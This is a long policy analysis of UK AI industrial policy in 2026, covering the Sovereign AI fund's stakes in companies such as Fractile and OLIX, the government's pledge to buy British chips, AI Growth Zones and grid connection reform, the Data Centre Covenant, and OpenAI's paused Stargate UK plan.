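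The fund can invest in a foreign-owned company if it is "anchored in the UK", which the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) defines as having its founders, leadership, headquarters or a large share of its staff in the country. The fund will also pay the legal fees of a foreign-registered start-up that wants to become a UK company. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Cavanaugh and Singer count Isomorphic among the foreign companies that Britain has attracted, while the fund presents it as a British success.

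Investments usually range from £1 million to £10 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives, gives an upper limit of £20 million. The government invests on market terms alongside private investors, so its share depends on the size of the investment and the value of the company. For example, £10 million would buy about 3% of a company worth $450 million, or 0.2% of one worth £5 billion. Boardwave describes the taxpayer as "effectively the limited partner", the investor who supplies a venture fund's money and expects a return but leaves the decisions to the fund's managers.

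Other venture firms can offer capital, so the fund relies on four further benefits to stand out.

- **Computing time.** A start-up can get up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers, equivalent to running 1,000 GPUs for six weeks. That is more than 80 times what the UCL and Moorfields researchers needed for their eye-disease model.
- **Visas.** The Home Office decides applications within one working day, and the government pays for the first ten research hires at each company. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts the saving at £3,000 to £14,000 a person. For most of these companies the speed is probably worth more than the money.
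- **Public contracts.** Sovereign AI runs a £180 million scheme that pays small companies to develop technology for the public sector. It opened with an £80 million round in April, and the Treasury and Cabinet Office followed in August with HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026).
- **Grants.** Between April and June the fund invited bids for $1.3 million to $12 million each to build datasets and automated laboratories, according to *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), a US government market briefing. It hoped to start a larger programme later in the year, subject to approval.

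The fund has asked some companies for a right of first refusal in return for computing time. This lets it make an agreed investment in the company's next funding round before the company offers it to anyone else. Kendall said in April that the fund had signed five such deals. They give the public a chance to share in a company's success without paying for shares at the start, but the fund can use the right only if it has the cash to invest later.

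### The investments so far

By early December 2026 the fund had announced stakes in at least seven companies. The first was Callosum, announced at the fund's launch. Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs followed in May, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers*, a list of jobs at companies the fund has invested in, includes CuspAI. The Cabinet Office counted five stakes when it announced OLIX in July, so CuspAI must have joined by then. The Cabinet Office announced the Fractile stake in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) and the Agon stake in November.

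| Company | Announced | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April | Writes software that lets different types of AI chip work together |
| Ineffable Intelligence | By 20 May | Builds AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data; David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, leads it |
| Isomorphic Labs | By 20 May | Uses AI to design medicines; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind leads it |
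| CuspAI | By the end of July | Uses AI to design new materials |
| OLIX | 30 July | Designs chips for inference, each specialised for one part of a model's work |
| Fractile | 11 November | Designs chips and software for faster, cheaper inference |
| Agon | 23 November | Builds a simulated battlefield for training and testing military AI |

According to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*, the fund does not comment on how much it invests in each company, so the published amounts are for whole funding rounds. OLIX raised a nine-figure sum from all its investors combined. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, and a second public investor, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, also took part. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) confirms that the state's contribution is undisclosed.

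Fractile is the largest deal and the hardest to interpret. The company raised more than £500 million and is now worth over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office. Before the announcement, the Telegraph reported that the fund itself was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds", as summarised in Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. That would be at least ten times the £20 million limit and would spend a large part of the fund on one company. The reporter may have included money from the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor that joined the same round, or the fund may have made an exception. The government has not published how much each invested. It should, because the public cannot judge whether the fund is spreading its risks without knowing whether one company accounts for 2% of its money or 40%.

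Six companies received computing time in April. Prima Mente studies brain diseases such as Alzheimer's, and Twig Bio engineers microbes to make industrial ingredients. Cosine builds coding tools that defence customers can run without an internet connection. Cursive develops AI agents that keep learning as people use them, Odyssey builds models that simulate the physical world, and Doubleword makes AI models cheaper to run. The fund was then discussing computing time with about 30 more firms, but by August it had supported 11 companies in total, the original six and the five in which it had taken stakes.

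The contracts scheme has been slower still. The first two awards came on 2 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite will receive £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without rebuilding their systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to run openly available models for the government on computers in the UK, with the aim of halving the cost per unit of output. Both companies keep the intellectual property. The two contracts total less than 3% of the £180 million.

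It is too early to measure financial returns, since the oldest stake was less than eight months old in December. But the Cabinet Office reports that Doubleword has already tripled the efficiency of running models on Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer.

### The promise to buy British chips

Because a chip company can spend years and hundreds of millions of pounds before it sells anything, the government promised to be an early customer. TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* dates the original £100 million scheme to 20 November 2025. Kendall presented a larger version at London Tech Week in June 2026. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the aim was to stop such firms leaving for the United States.

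The scheme is an advance market commitment, in which a buyer agrees to purchase a product before it reaches the market. The developer still has to deliver the product, but can meanwhile show investors that it has a customer. In the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), DSIT raised the commitment to £150 million and proposed spending another £250 million on other specialised chips. All £400 million is for parts of a new £750 million public supercomputer.

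DSIT expected to award the first contracts in the summer, but the new business department announced them on 6 December. They were worth £146.8 million and went to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, an Oxford company whose processors calculate with light. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) forecasts 450 jobs. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the government did not publish each company's share or a delivery timetable, and that the first phase of the supercomputer should start in early 2028. Researchers will therefore probably wait more than a year to use the chips.

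In July, Cavanaugh and Singer named Fractile and OLIX as examples of a growing British industry, some of it supported by the fund or by ARIA, the research agency that Clifford once chaired, but did not specify which companies each had supported. The fund has now invested in both companies and announced both deals after they wrote. The government has not named ARIA as an investor in either round, though ARIA may have provided an earlier research grant. ARIA's role in the hardware plan is to fund the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies can test new chips on realistic AI tasks. It put in £50 million, and DSIT promised at least £20 million more. Lumai has a government contract but no announced investment from the fund.

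The government now owns shares in Fractile and OLIX and is one of their first customers. DSIT intended this because it wanted public investment to lead to public orders, and a first sale should make the government's shares more valuable. Holding both roles also creates a conflict of interest. If Fractile delivered its chips late or they performed badly, officials would have to choose between enforcing the contract and protecting the investment. Publishing the performance targets in the contracts would make that choice easier to check.

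### Narayan's case for leverage

Drawing on Kendall's idea of Britain as an indispensable partner, Narayan argues that Britain should use the fund to back fields where it is already strong, so that countries that need its products keep supplying what it lacks. When the fund invested in OLIX, Narayan said, "Countries that build chips will build leverage."

The fund's managers describe the same idea as building a "sovereign edge" instead of a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. Chips are a natural choice because Britain is home to Arm, whose designs are in most of the world's phones, and to many experienced chip engineers. Running AI models also matters more than it did, which could help newcomers, since chips designed only for that job could beat general-purpose GPUs on cost and energy use.

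Fractile is a good test because it is working on this kind of chip and has attracted more private money than most of the fund's companies. Even if it succeeded and data centres around the world wanted its products, Britain would still depend on foreign suppliers in several ways.

The most serious problem is manufacturing. Fractile designs chips, but Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced ones. DSIT acknowledged in the hardware plan that such production "is concentrated globally" and difficult for small firms to access, and it proposed partnerships to secure "reliable access to overseas facilities". Britain's large chip plants make other kinds of component, and foreign companies such as Seagate and Vishay own some of them. Nvidia also relies on a foreign manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, so a crisis there could cut off both Nvidia's chips and their British alternative.

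Chip designers also need specialised software, most of which comes from American companies. Fractile's chips run finished models, so British developers would still need GPUs, mainly Nvidia's, to train new ones. Fractile's investors include Alphabet's growth fund CapitalG and the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint. Its biggest customers would probably be American too, because the hardware plan names large cloud companies and leading AI developers as the buyers British firms should seek.

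Success would still bring Britain skilled jobs, tax revenue, a second source of an important technology, and ownership of knowledge that is hard to copy. It would bring leverage only if foreign buyers had no good substitute and the British government could restrict supply. That power comes from export licences and the law on foreign takeovers rather than from a small shareholding, and these controls would apply to Fractile whether or not the fund owned any of it. Using them would also have drawbacks, since customers avoid suppliers whose governments might cut them off, and the United States could respond by restricting design software.

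The fund therefore contributes to leverage indirectly, because it can help a company survive and stay in Britain long enough for those legal powers to matter. The case is strongest for companies that might otherwise have moved or failed. It is weaker for Fractile, which had already raised £165 million in May, and for OLIX, which had raised $220 million earlier in the year, before the fund announced an investment in either.

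### Is £500 million enough?

Fractile's November round alone was bigger than the fund's original £500 million. Tech.eu's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a database entry covering four of the fund's deals, values those rounds at €2.3 billion combined, an average of €575 million. The largest technology companies spend far more. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, as Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the entire fund in a little over a day.

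The comparison shows that the fund could not pay for a leading general-purpose model or a large network of data centres. But the two sums buy different things, because Amazon's money goes mostly on buildings and equipment, whereas the fund buys small stakes in companies that also raise private money.

Mike Dixon complained in the House of Lords that Britain was spending about 0.3% as much as the leading companies. His figures imply about £1.5 billion of British spending in 2026, so his complaint covered more than the fund. The fund's £500 million would be 0.1% of the companies' £500 billion, even if it were all spent in one year. Baroness Anderson replied that technology would drive growth, but did not say whether Britain would concentrate on its advantages. Computer Weekly reported that, in answer to other questions about AI, she said AI and science would be at the heart of all eight of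 the government's priority industries, which sounds like a broad approach.

In its May strategy, the fund promised to compete by concentrating its resources and ruled out trying to outspend larger economies. Wise had defended the size of its investments in April, when American AI companies were raising billions. He argued that sums of this size could change a company's course, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026).

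Wise is right about very young companies, because a firm with ten employees can do a lot with £5 million, free computing time and quick visas. The argument does not apply to a £500 million round, where £10 million is 2% of the total and the company could probably have found it elsewhere. The fund tells founders that it usually invests early, "where our backing can have an outsized impact", yet some of its best-known deals are in companies that large investors were already competing to back. Joining those rounds may still bring good returns and useful contacts, but it has less effect on which British companies exist.

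The harder problem is funding a company the fund backed early once it needs hundreds of millions of pounds to grow. Kendall promised in June to change the law so that more pension money would reach British technology firms, though Dina (2026), in *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups*, pointed out that American companies still dominated the government's own AI contracts. The British Business Bank will also put up to £150 million, its largest such investment, into a new fund for hardware companies run by an American firm, Playground Global. If most later funding still comes from American investors, they may gain control of British start-ups even if the engineers stay in Britain.

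### What the move to the business department changed

The fund's terms look much the same as before DSIT closed. Wise, Ashman and Kant still run it, and it still advertises the same funding, visas and computing time. Lord Tarassenko's fear of a lost year has not come true. The fund announced its OLIX investment ten days after Burnham took office, though its managers must have done most of the work under DSIT. The next stake on record, in Fractile, came more than three months later. The reorganisation may have caused that gap, but a fund that makes a handful of investments a year would have gaps anyway.

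The Cabinet Office and the business department share control of the unit, according to Raconteur, although Anderson said it would move to DBIST. The investment announcements support Raconteur's report. The Cabinet Office has published all three since July, and the business department joined it for OLIX and Fractile but not for Agon.

DBIST brings the fund closer to other public investors and buyers. It announced the chip contracts jointly with the Cabinet Office, and it works with the British Business Bank. But the bank had already invested alongside the fund in Ineffable Intelligence in May, so that partnership did not depend on the move. Ministers' aims for the money have changed more clearly. Under Kendall, they talked mostly about founders and national power. Reynolds presents the Fractile deal as part of "reindustrialisation", with jobs in Bristol, and the fund's new interest in physical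 and industrial AI fits that aim.

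## AI Growth Zones

AI Growth Zones are places where data centres get help with planning and electricity. Ministers designated five zones between January 2025 and January 2026. Private companies pay for almost all of the construction. The biggest problem the zones are meant to solve is access to electricity, because a developer with land, money and planning permission may still wait years for a grid connection.

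### How the grid connection queue works

A developer who needs a large electricity supply applies to NESO, which manages connections to the high-voltage transmission network, or to the company that runs the local distribution network. Engineers work out whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and what the network companies would have to build. The developer then receives an offer with a connection date. Accepting the offer secures a place in the grid connection queue, the list of projects waiting to draw power from the network or supply power to it. Data centres wait up to eight years, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026), and some projects wait longer.

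The part of the grid connection queue for projects that use electricity tripled in seven months, from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. About 315 data centres accounted for 73 GW of that. Great Britain's total electricity use peaked at 45 GW in 2025, and *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) puts the data centres already connected at about 2 GW. Forty projects, each requesting 500 MW or more, made up 43% of the data centre total in the queue.

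Developers will never build most of the 73 GW of data centres in the queue. Ofgem calculated that building them all would cost £693 billion, about 23% of Britain's annual GDP. To meet its 2030 target, the government needs only roughly 4 GW of new AI data centres, about an eighteenth of the capacity in the queue.

The queue grew because places were cheap to get and valuable to hold. Applicants paid for little more than paperwork and engineering studies. Land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them, so some firms specialise in assembling such sites and selling them on. A firm can apply for several sites and profit even if it sells only one. Holding a place also gives a developer the option to build, with no obligation. Between May 2024 and August 2025, the developers of at least 9 GW of battery projects changed their connection requests to data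 centres.

Speculative applications do harm even if nobody builds anything. Network companies use the queue to decide where to put new lines, so false demand can lead them to plan the wrong ones, and consumers bear the cost. Viable projects also get stuck behind projects that will never open. Planning permission does not solve the problem. In August 2026, after a data centre near Heathrow won approval, Ofgem warned that new projects risked holding up investment in the grid (Koopman, 2026, *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*).

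### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

The 2025 reform mainly affected power stations and batteries. To get a firm offer, a project must now be "ready", meaning its developer can build it, and "needed", meaning it fits national energy plans. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that the queue fell from more than 700 GW to 283 GW as a result. But connection dates are still unreliable. Of 340 advanced projects promised a protected date, 210 will have either the date or the connection point changed.

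Data centres largely escaped this reform. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that NESO treated every project that uses electricity as "needed", so data centres only had to pass the readiness test. Ofgem and the government began a second round of changes in February 2026 to deal with this.

The most detailed proposal would require a data centre asking for more than 40 MW to guarantee a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted a connection offer. For a 100 MW site, that would come to between £24 million and £71 million, against a construction cost of about £950 million. The developer would get the money back when the site started drawing power, and lose it if the project collapsed. Developers would also have to prove at set stages that they had finance, had ordered equipment and had a credible customer. The customer requirement could be the hardest to meet,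 because a data centre usually needs a commitment from a main customer, known as an anchor tenant, to be worth financing, and that customer may want a firm connection date before signing.

Of the 120 organisations that responded to Ofgem's earlier call for views, 76 supported some kind of fee. Only 18 backed the version Ofgem now prefers, in which the developer guarantees the full amount at the start. More favoured returning the money in stages or raising the commitment over time. Ofgem prefers the full upfront guarantee because it would deter speculators most and be simple to run, though it would be harder on small developers with serious plans.

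Two other changes should help the projects that remain. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* is a March 2026 consultation on using new legal powers to give strategically important projects priority in the queue. Ofgem is also working on rules that would let developers build their own high-voltage connections instead of waiting for a network company, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

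Most of this is still at the proposal stage. Ofgem's consultation on the deposit closed on 16 September, and the regulator planned to decide later in 2026. Healey promised faster connections for data centres in the October Budget, but Koopman pointed out in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026) that projects were also getting stuck in the planning system, which faster connections would not fix.

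### What designation gives a site

To become a zone, a site generally has to show that it could get at least 500 MW of power by 2030. A 500 MW data centre running at full power would use about 4.4 TWh a year, almost as much as all the data centres that government statisticians metered in 2024. Ministers chose Culham, in Oxfordshire, before formal applications opened in April 2025, so it did not go through the normal process (Kavanagh, 2025, *UK reveals second AI Growth Zone with Stellium, QTS in NE England*).

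DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (November 2025) set out most of the zones' benefits. The most valuable is priority for electricity. DSIT proposed offering zones the capacity freed when other projects leave the grid connection queue, and reserving future capacity for them at particular connection points. A government service also gives zones engineering help to find ways around connection delays. The law firm CMS concluded in its *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026) that ministers will always treat data centres in the zones as strategically important.

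The planning help applies mainly in England. DSIT promised national policy that would give significant weight to the zones, and £4.5 million for a team of specialists to support councils that rarely handle such large applications. Ministers can protect land for a zone's later expansion, and can "call in" an application, taking the decision away from the council. DSIT hoped to cut decision times from 18 months to 12 for the largest projects, which use a separate national process.

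For 25 years, English councils will also keep all the growth in business rates (the tax on commercial property) from their zones. DSIT expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. Every zone in Britain can get up to £5 million to help local firms adopt AI and to support research and start-ups. Each zone has an account manager in the AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit, which DSIT set up in January 2026 as a single point of contact for investors.

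The zones do not all get the same benefits, because planning and local taxes are devolved and the electricity discount covers only some regions. Only the North East combines the English planning measures, retained business rates and the electricity discount. Culham gets the first two, while Lanarkshire gets the discount and separate Scottish tax relief on new buildings. The two Welsh zones get none of the three, although DSIT promised to work with the Welsh government on planning.

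### The electricity discount

Scottish wind farms sometimes produce more electricity than the power lines to England can carry. NESO then pays them to switch off and pays power stations further south, often gas plants, to generate instead. A data centre in Scotland can use some of the surplus and reduce these payments, known as constraint costs. DSIT proposed to pass on the savings by exempting data centres in eligible zones from part of the system costs that large electricity users pay.

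The discount is worth up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria, which does not yet have a zone, and £14 in the North East. It should start in April 2027 if Parliament passes the legislation in time, and the government will review it in 2030. A 100 MW data centre running at full power all year would use 876,000 MWh and save up to £21 million in Scotland, £14 million in Cumbria or £12.3 million in the North East.

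Actual savings would probably be lower. DSIT based the rates on a 500 MW data centre, which it estimated would save up to £80 million a year. At full power in Scotland, the site would save £105 million, so DSIT seems to have assumed that it would use about three-quarters of its capacity. On the same assumption, a 100 MW site would save £16 million. Investors also cannot count on the discount for long, because the review comes three years after it starts and a data centre should run for much longer.

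According to DSIT, other electricity customers will pay nothing extra because the discount will come out of the savings. That is plausible on windy days, but a data centre also runs on calm days, when Scotland has no surplus and the site adds to demand. If the discount exceeded the savings, someone else would have to cover the difference. Briefly's *Brits to foot power bill for datacenters under UK AI plans* carried a press report objecting that if the government paid, people would be subsidising data centres through their taxes. DSIT declined to comment. It had left the method of calculating the discount to a later consultation, so nobody could yet check whether other customers would pay nothing extra.

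### Pledges and progress in the five zones

The table compares the announcements with the progress reported by December 2026. For every zone except Culham, the power column shows the minimum required to enter the programme.

| Zone | Designated | Promised power | Investment announced | Jobs forecast | Consent, power or construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | 100 MW, rising to 500 MW | Not itemised in the official total | Not itemised | No reported progress on any of the three |
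| North East England (Blyth and Cobalt Park) | September 2025 | At least 500 MW | £10 billion from Blackstone, plus an estimated £20 billion | More than 5,000 | Planning permission for ten data centres since March 2025; OpenAI's project paused |
| North Wales | 13 November 2025 | At least 500 MW | No investment partner at launch | 3,450 | No reported progress on any of the three |
| South Wales | 20 November 2025 | At least 500 MW | £10 billion | More than 5,000 | First commercial commitment for capacity |
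| Lanarkshire | 29 January 2026 | At least 500 MW | £8.2 billion | 3,400 | £300 million raised to expand one data centre and build another |

In January 2026, DSIT credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The investment total is the sum of the £10 billion pledged by Blackstone, the £10 billion for South Wales and the £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire, so it appears to include nothing for Culham or North Wales. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes that the official figures are mainly commitments and forecasts, so they do not show how much companies have spent.

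The North East zone has the biggest gap between announced and committed investment. When ministers announced the zone, Kendall spoke of "a potential £30bn", and Computer Weekly reported that new partners were expected to provide £20 billion of it. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, later used a freedom of information request to ask where the £20 billion came from. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), DSIT replied that the figure, which no company had committed, was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply.

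EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the group's report, also argues that the zone added no data centres, because ten already had planning permission and no others were planned. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, but designation could still get those ten built sooner, since planning permission does not guarantee them electricity or customers.

Lanarkshire has made the clearest progress. The zone surrounds a data centre in Airdrie run by the Scottish company DataVita. DataVita's partner CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, accounts for £1.5 billion of the £8.2 billion, according to MLex's *UK’s fourth low-regulation AI Growth Zone to be sited in Scotland* (2026). Narayan announced the designation in the Commons, and UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026) records a minister repeating the announcement in the Lords.

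In August 2026 DataVita's zone secured £300 million to expand the existing data centre and build a second (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). This is less than 4% of the amount pledged. The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, guaranteed £202 million of the £300 million, or about two-thirds, so taxpayers would bear much of the loss if the project could not repay its lenders.

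The North Wales zone started furthest behind. It had no investment partner when ministers announced it, and the government would not release the £5 million for local programmes until it found one, according to Data Centre Review's *New North Wales AI Growth Zone promises to create 3,400 jobs*. The government advertised nearly 6,500 jobs for the area, but about 3,000 of those were linked to new nuclear reactors. DSIT cited the same reactors as an example of putting zones near renewable power, but nuclear power is low-carbon rather than renewable, and the reactors are not due to generate electricity until the mid-2030s.

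### Burnham's covenant and the objections

Burnham's government kept the target of 6 GW by 2030 but attached conditions to its help for data centres. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, sets tests on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and national security. It encourages all data centres to meet these tests, but those that ministers consider strategic must do so to receive extra support. A ministerial "control centre" will help them get planning decisions and power faster. Woollacott's *Data Centre Covenant* (2026) quotes the government as saying that it will support developers in exchange for "lasting benefits for communities".

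The covenant applies to strategic data centres anywhere, so growth zones may lose some of their advantage over other sites. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that, according to lawyers, uncertainty about the conditions could complicate investment. The government could reduce that uncertainty by explaining how much a developer must invest locally and what happens if it breaks a promise after getting its connection.

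The Treasury argues that data centres can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. This works where the grid has spare capacity. Elsewhere, network companies have to build new lines and substations, which Ofgem expects to become more common as projects grow. Under the covenant, developers must cover any energy costs they create. But the growth zone discount excuses some developers from part of the electricity system's costs, which is consistent with the covenant only if their location saves the system at least as much.

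**Water.** Some data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, while others recirculate water in a closed loop or use air. In techUK's 2025 survey of English sites, about half used cooling systems that need no water. This suggests water use varies too much to justify objecting to every data centre on those grounds, but the survey relied on companies that chose to answer. The covenant requires strategic data centres to publish their water use every year and limit their demand on public supplies. Existing operators are only encouraged to do the same, so the national figures will remain incomplete.

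Some developers want to burn gas on site while they wait for a grid connection. They are considering gas turbines for projects near Slough and Cardiff, and in Buckinghamshire and Bedfordshire (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*). A 100 MW data centre running on gas all year would emit roughly 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A government spokesperson told Alexander that data centres should use clean British power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". But the covenant offers strategic data centres permission to generate power on site until their connection is ready, and with waits of several years, that exception could become common.

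Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, told Alexander that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and that Britain risked repeating Ireland's mistakes. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and Paul Murphy, an Irish member of parliament, said they had absorbed all the renewable power added since 2017. The comparison is a useful warning about total electricity use, though data centres use only about 2% of Britain's electricity so far. It is less convincing for Scotland, because Ireland's data centres cluster around Dublin and Scotland has surplus wind power. It applies better to Slough, where data centres already dominate electricity demand.

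The grid operator, NESO, wants some data centres in Scotland. Its chief executive, Fintan Slye, told an industry conference in May that moving there was "actually helpful to the system". But developers have announced or planned at least 6 GW of projects in Scotland, as much as the government wants in the whole UK. NESO said that up to 20% of future data centre demand could go to Scotland, and later told Alexander that this was not a forecast or a target. At some point new demand would use up Scotland's surplus electricity and require more power stations or lines.

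Birtwistle's estimate of 50 to 100 permanent staff at a full-scale data centre is hard to reconcile with forecasts of thousands of jobs in each zone, which include construction and work at other companies. Of the 3,400 jobs expected in Lanarkshire, about 800 are in AI research, engineering and data centre operations, according to techUK's *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* (2026). The developers also promised at least 50 apprenticeships. The £8.2 billion works out at £2.4 million for each of the 3,400 jobs, or about £10 million for each of the 800. Data centres are an expensive way to create jobs, though they may be worth building for other reasons. The covenant asks developers for training places and for jobs that last beyond construction, but sets no number for either.

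**Local consent.** Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October, criticised the government for pressing ahead with the zones without a national public consultation. The group found that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. This does not prove that ministers acted improperly, since they needed to talk to investors to plan the zones, but it helps to explain why the early policy dealt with companies' problems in much more detail than residents' concerns.

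The government requires strategic developers to agree a Local Benefit Plan with the area. They have to invest in local priorities such as transport, parks and town centres, in proportion to the size of the project and on top of what planning rules already require. In Lanarkshire, the developers have promised a community fund of up to £543 million over 15 years. Residents will get a say in how such money is spent, but they may have less say in whether the data centre is built, particularly in England, where ministers can take the decision away from the council.

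Narayan had tried a different approach at London Tech Week in June, when he launched a competition for data centre designs that people could be proud of (Saran, 2026, *UK minister for AI calls for more attractive datacentre builds*). More attractive buildings could ease complaints about huge windowless sheds, but would not affect bills or emissions.

Despite these objections, the growth minister said in November 2026 that construction would continue, according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*. Britain is preparing to move data centres it considers strategic towards the front of its connection queue, whereas Denmark has moved data centres to the back of its own.

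### How the zones fit Burnham's regional policy

The zones suit Burnham's aim of moving economic power away from London better than most policies he inherited. Four of the five are in Wales, Scotland or the North East, while most existing capacity is in or near London. The Cabinet Office presented the Lanarkshire deal as part of "good growth in every postcode", and HM Treasury described its October AI package in similar terms.

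Whether those regions benefit depends on how much of the income and employment stays there. A data centre in Blyth could belong to an American investor, serve customers in London and employ fewer than 100 people. The area would gain mainly from construction work, local taxes and whatever the developer had agreed to pay. Retained business rates are one of the most useful parts of the policy for an English council because the money arrives every year and local politicians decide how to spend it. DSIT estimates that one completed site would bring in £125 million to £250 million over 25 years.

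Dods Political Intelligence argues that Burnham's devolution plans could strongly affect how much each area gains. Mayors could link data centres to local colleges, suppliers and heating networks more easily than officials in London could. For now, ministers choose the zones. DSIT said in January that it would designate a small number of additional zones, and in August North Lincolnshire Council was still asking to be included (Lepone, 2026, *North Lincolnshire reveals progress in AI growth*).

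## OpenAI's paused Stargate UK project

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was the best-known company linked to the North East growth zone. In September 2025 it announced Stargate UK, a plan to run its AI models on thousands of chips in British data centres. It paused the plan seven months later, citing energy costs and regulation. People inside and outside government have since disagreed about whether those were the real reasons and how substantial the project was when it was paused.

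### The September 2025 announcement

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for securing computing power. It began in the United States in January 2025, and OpenAI later offered smaller versions to other governments. It announced the British version on 16 September 2025, to coincide with President Donald Trump's state visit. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) explains that some customers need their data to stay under British jurisdiction, for example in public services, finance, research and national security. With chips in Britain, OpenAI could run its models for those customers without sending their data abroad.

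Under the plan, Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power, would install and run chips supplied by Nvidia, with OpenAI as the customer. Knobloch, in *High energy costs and regulations*, cites a Politico report that OpenAI planned to rent the chips from Nscale.

OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first three months of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying what a facility produces, in this case computing time, so OpenAI was promising to consider becoming a customer.

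The companies expected to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026) and other press reports add Blyth, about ten miles up the coast in the same growth zone. The American investor Blackstone plans a £10 billion data centre campus at Blyth. The North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* (2025) treats the two projects as separate, so OpenAI's pause did not stop Blackstone's project.

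Stargate UK was small for a Stargate project. Nscale planned 50 MW of capacity for 23,040 GPUs at its Essex site, or about 2.2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. At roughly 2 kW per chip, the 8,000 GPUs in Stargate UK's first phase would need 16 MW, and the 31,000 in the full plan would need 62 MW. The regional authority expects the whole North East zone to reach 1,100 MW within six years, so even the full plan would use less than 6% of its capacity. Cobalt Park already has about 35 MW of data centre capacity, so the first phase might have fitted into existing buildings if they had enough room and the right cooling. The full plan would have needed new ones.

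### What was binding

Ministers and companies published three documents about the partnership in the summer of 2025. None of them obliged OpenAI to rent a single chip.

| Document | Date | What it covered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum between DSIT and OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Possible use of OpenAI's models in government, and "exploring" a role for OpenAI in the growth zones | Voluntary and not legally binding |
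| Stargate UK announcement | 16 September 2025 | OpenAI to explore renting up to 8,000 GPUs, possibly 31,000 later | A company announcement with no contract or sum of money |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal | 18 September 2025 | Cooperation on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing | Creates no legal obligations and commits no funds |

DSIT published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) while Kyle was still technology secretary. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government set the diplomatic context for Stargate UK but does not mention the project.

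Officials described the plan more firmly than OpenAI did. The UK government wrote in *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched* that the first phase "will see up to 8,000 NVIDIA GPUs deployed early next year". The regional authority wrote that OpenAI would "take" the chips. Neither used the word "explore". "Up to 8,000" set no minimum, but few readers in North Tyneside would have taken it to include zero.

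OpenAI and Nscale may have signed a private contract afterwards, but neither announced one, so OpenAI broke no publicly known commitment when it paused the project. A firm rental agreement would have fixed the number of chips, the price, the start date and the number of years, and OpenAI would normally have had to pay even if it left the chips idle.

### The £31 billion package

The government announced Stargate UK alongside £31 billion of technology investment that it said American firms were "pouring" into the country. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists the pledges.

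| Company | Pledge | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and running costs over four years |
| Google | £5 billion | Construction, research and engineering over two years, including Google DeepMind |
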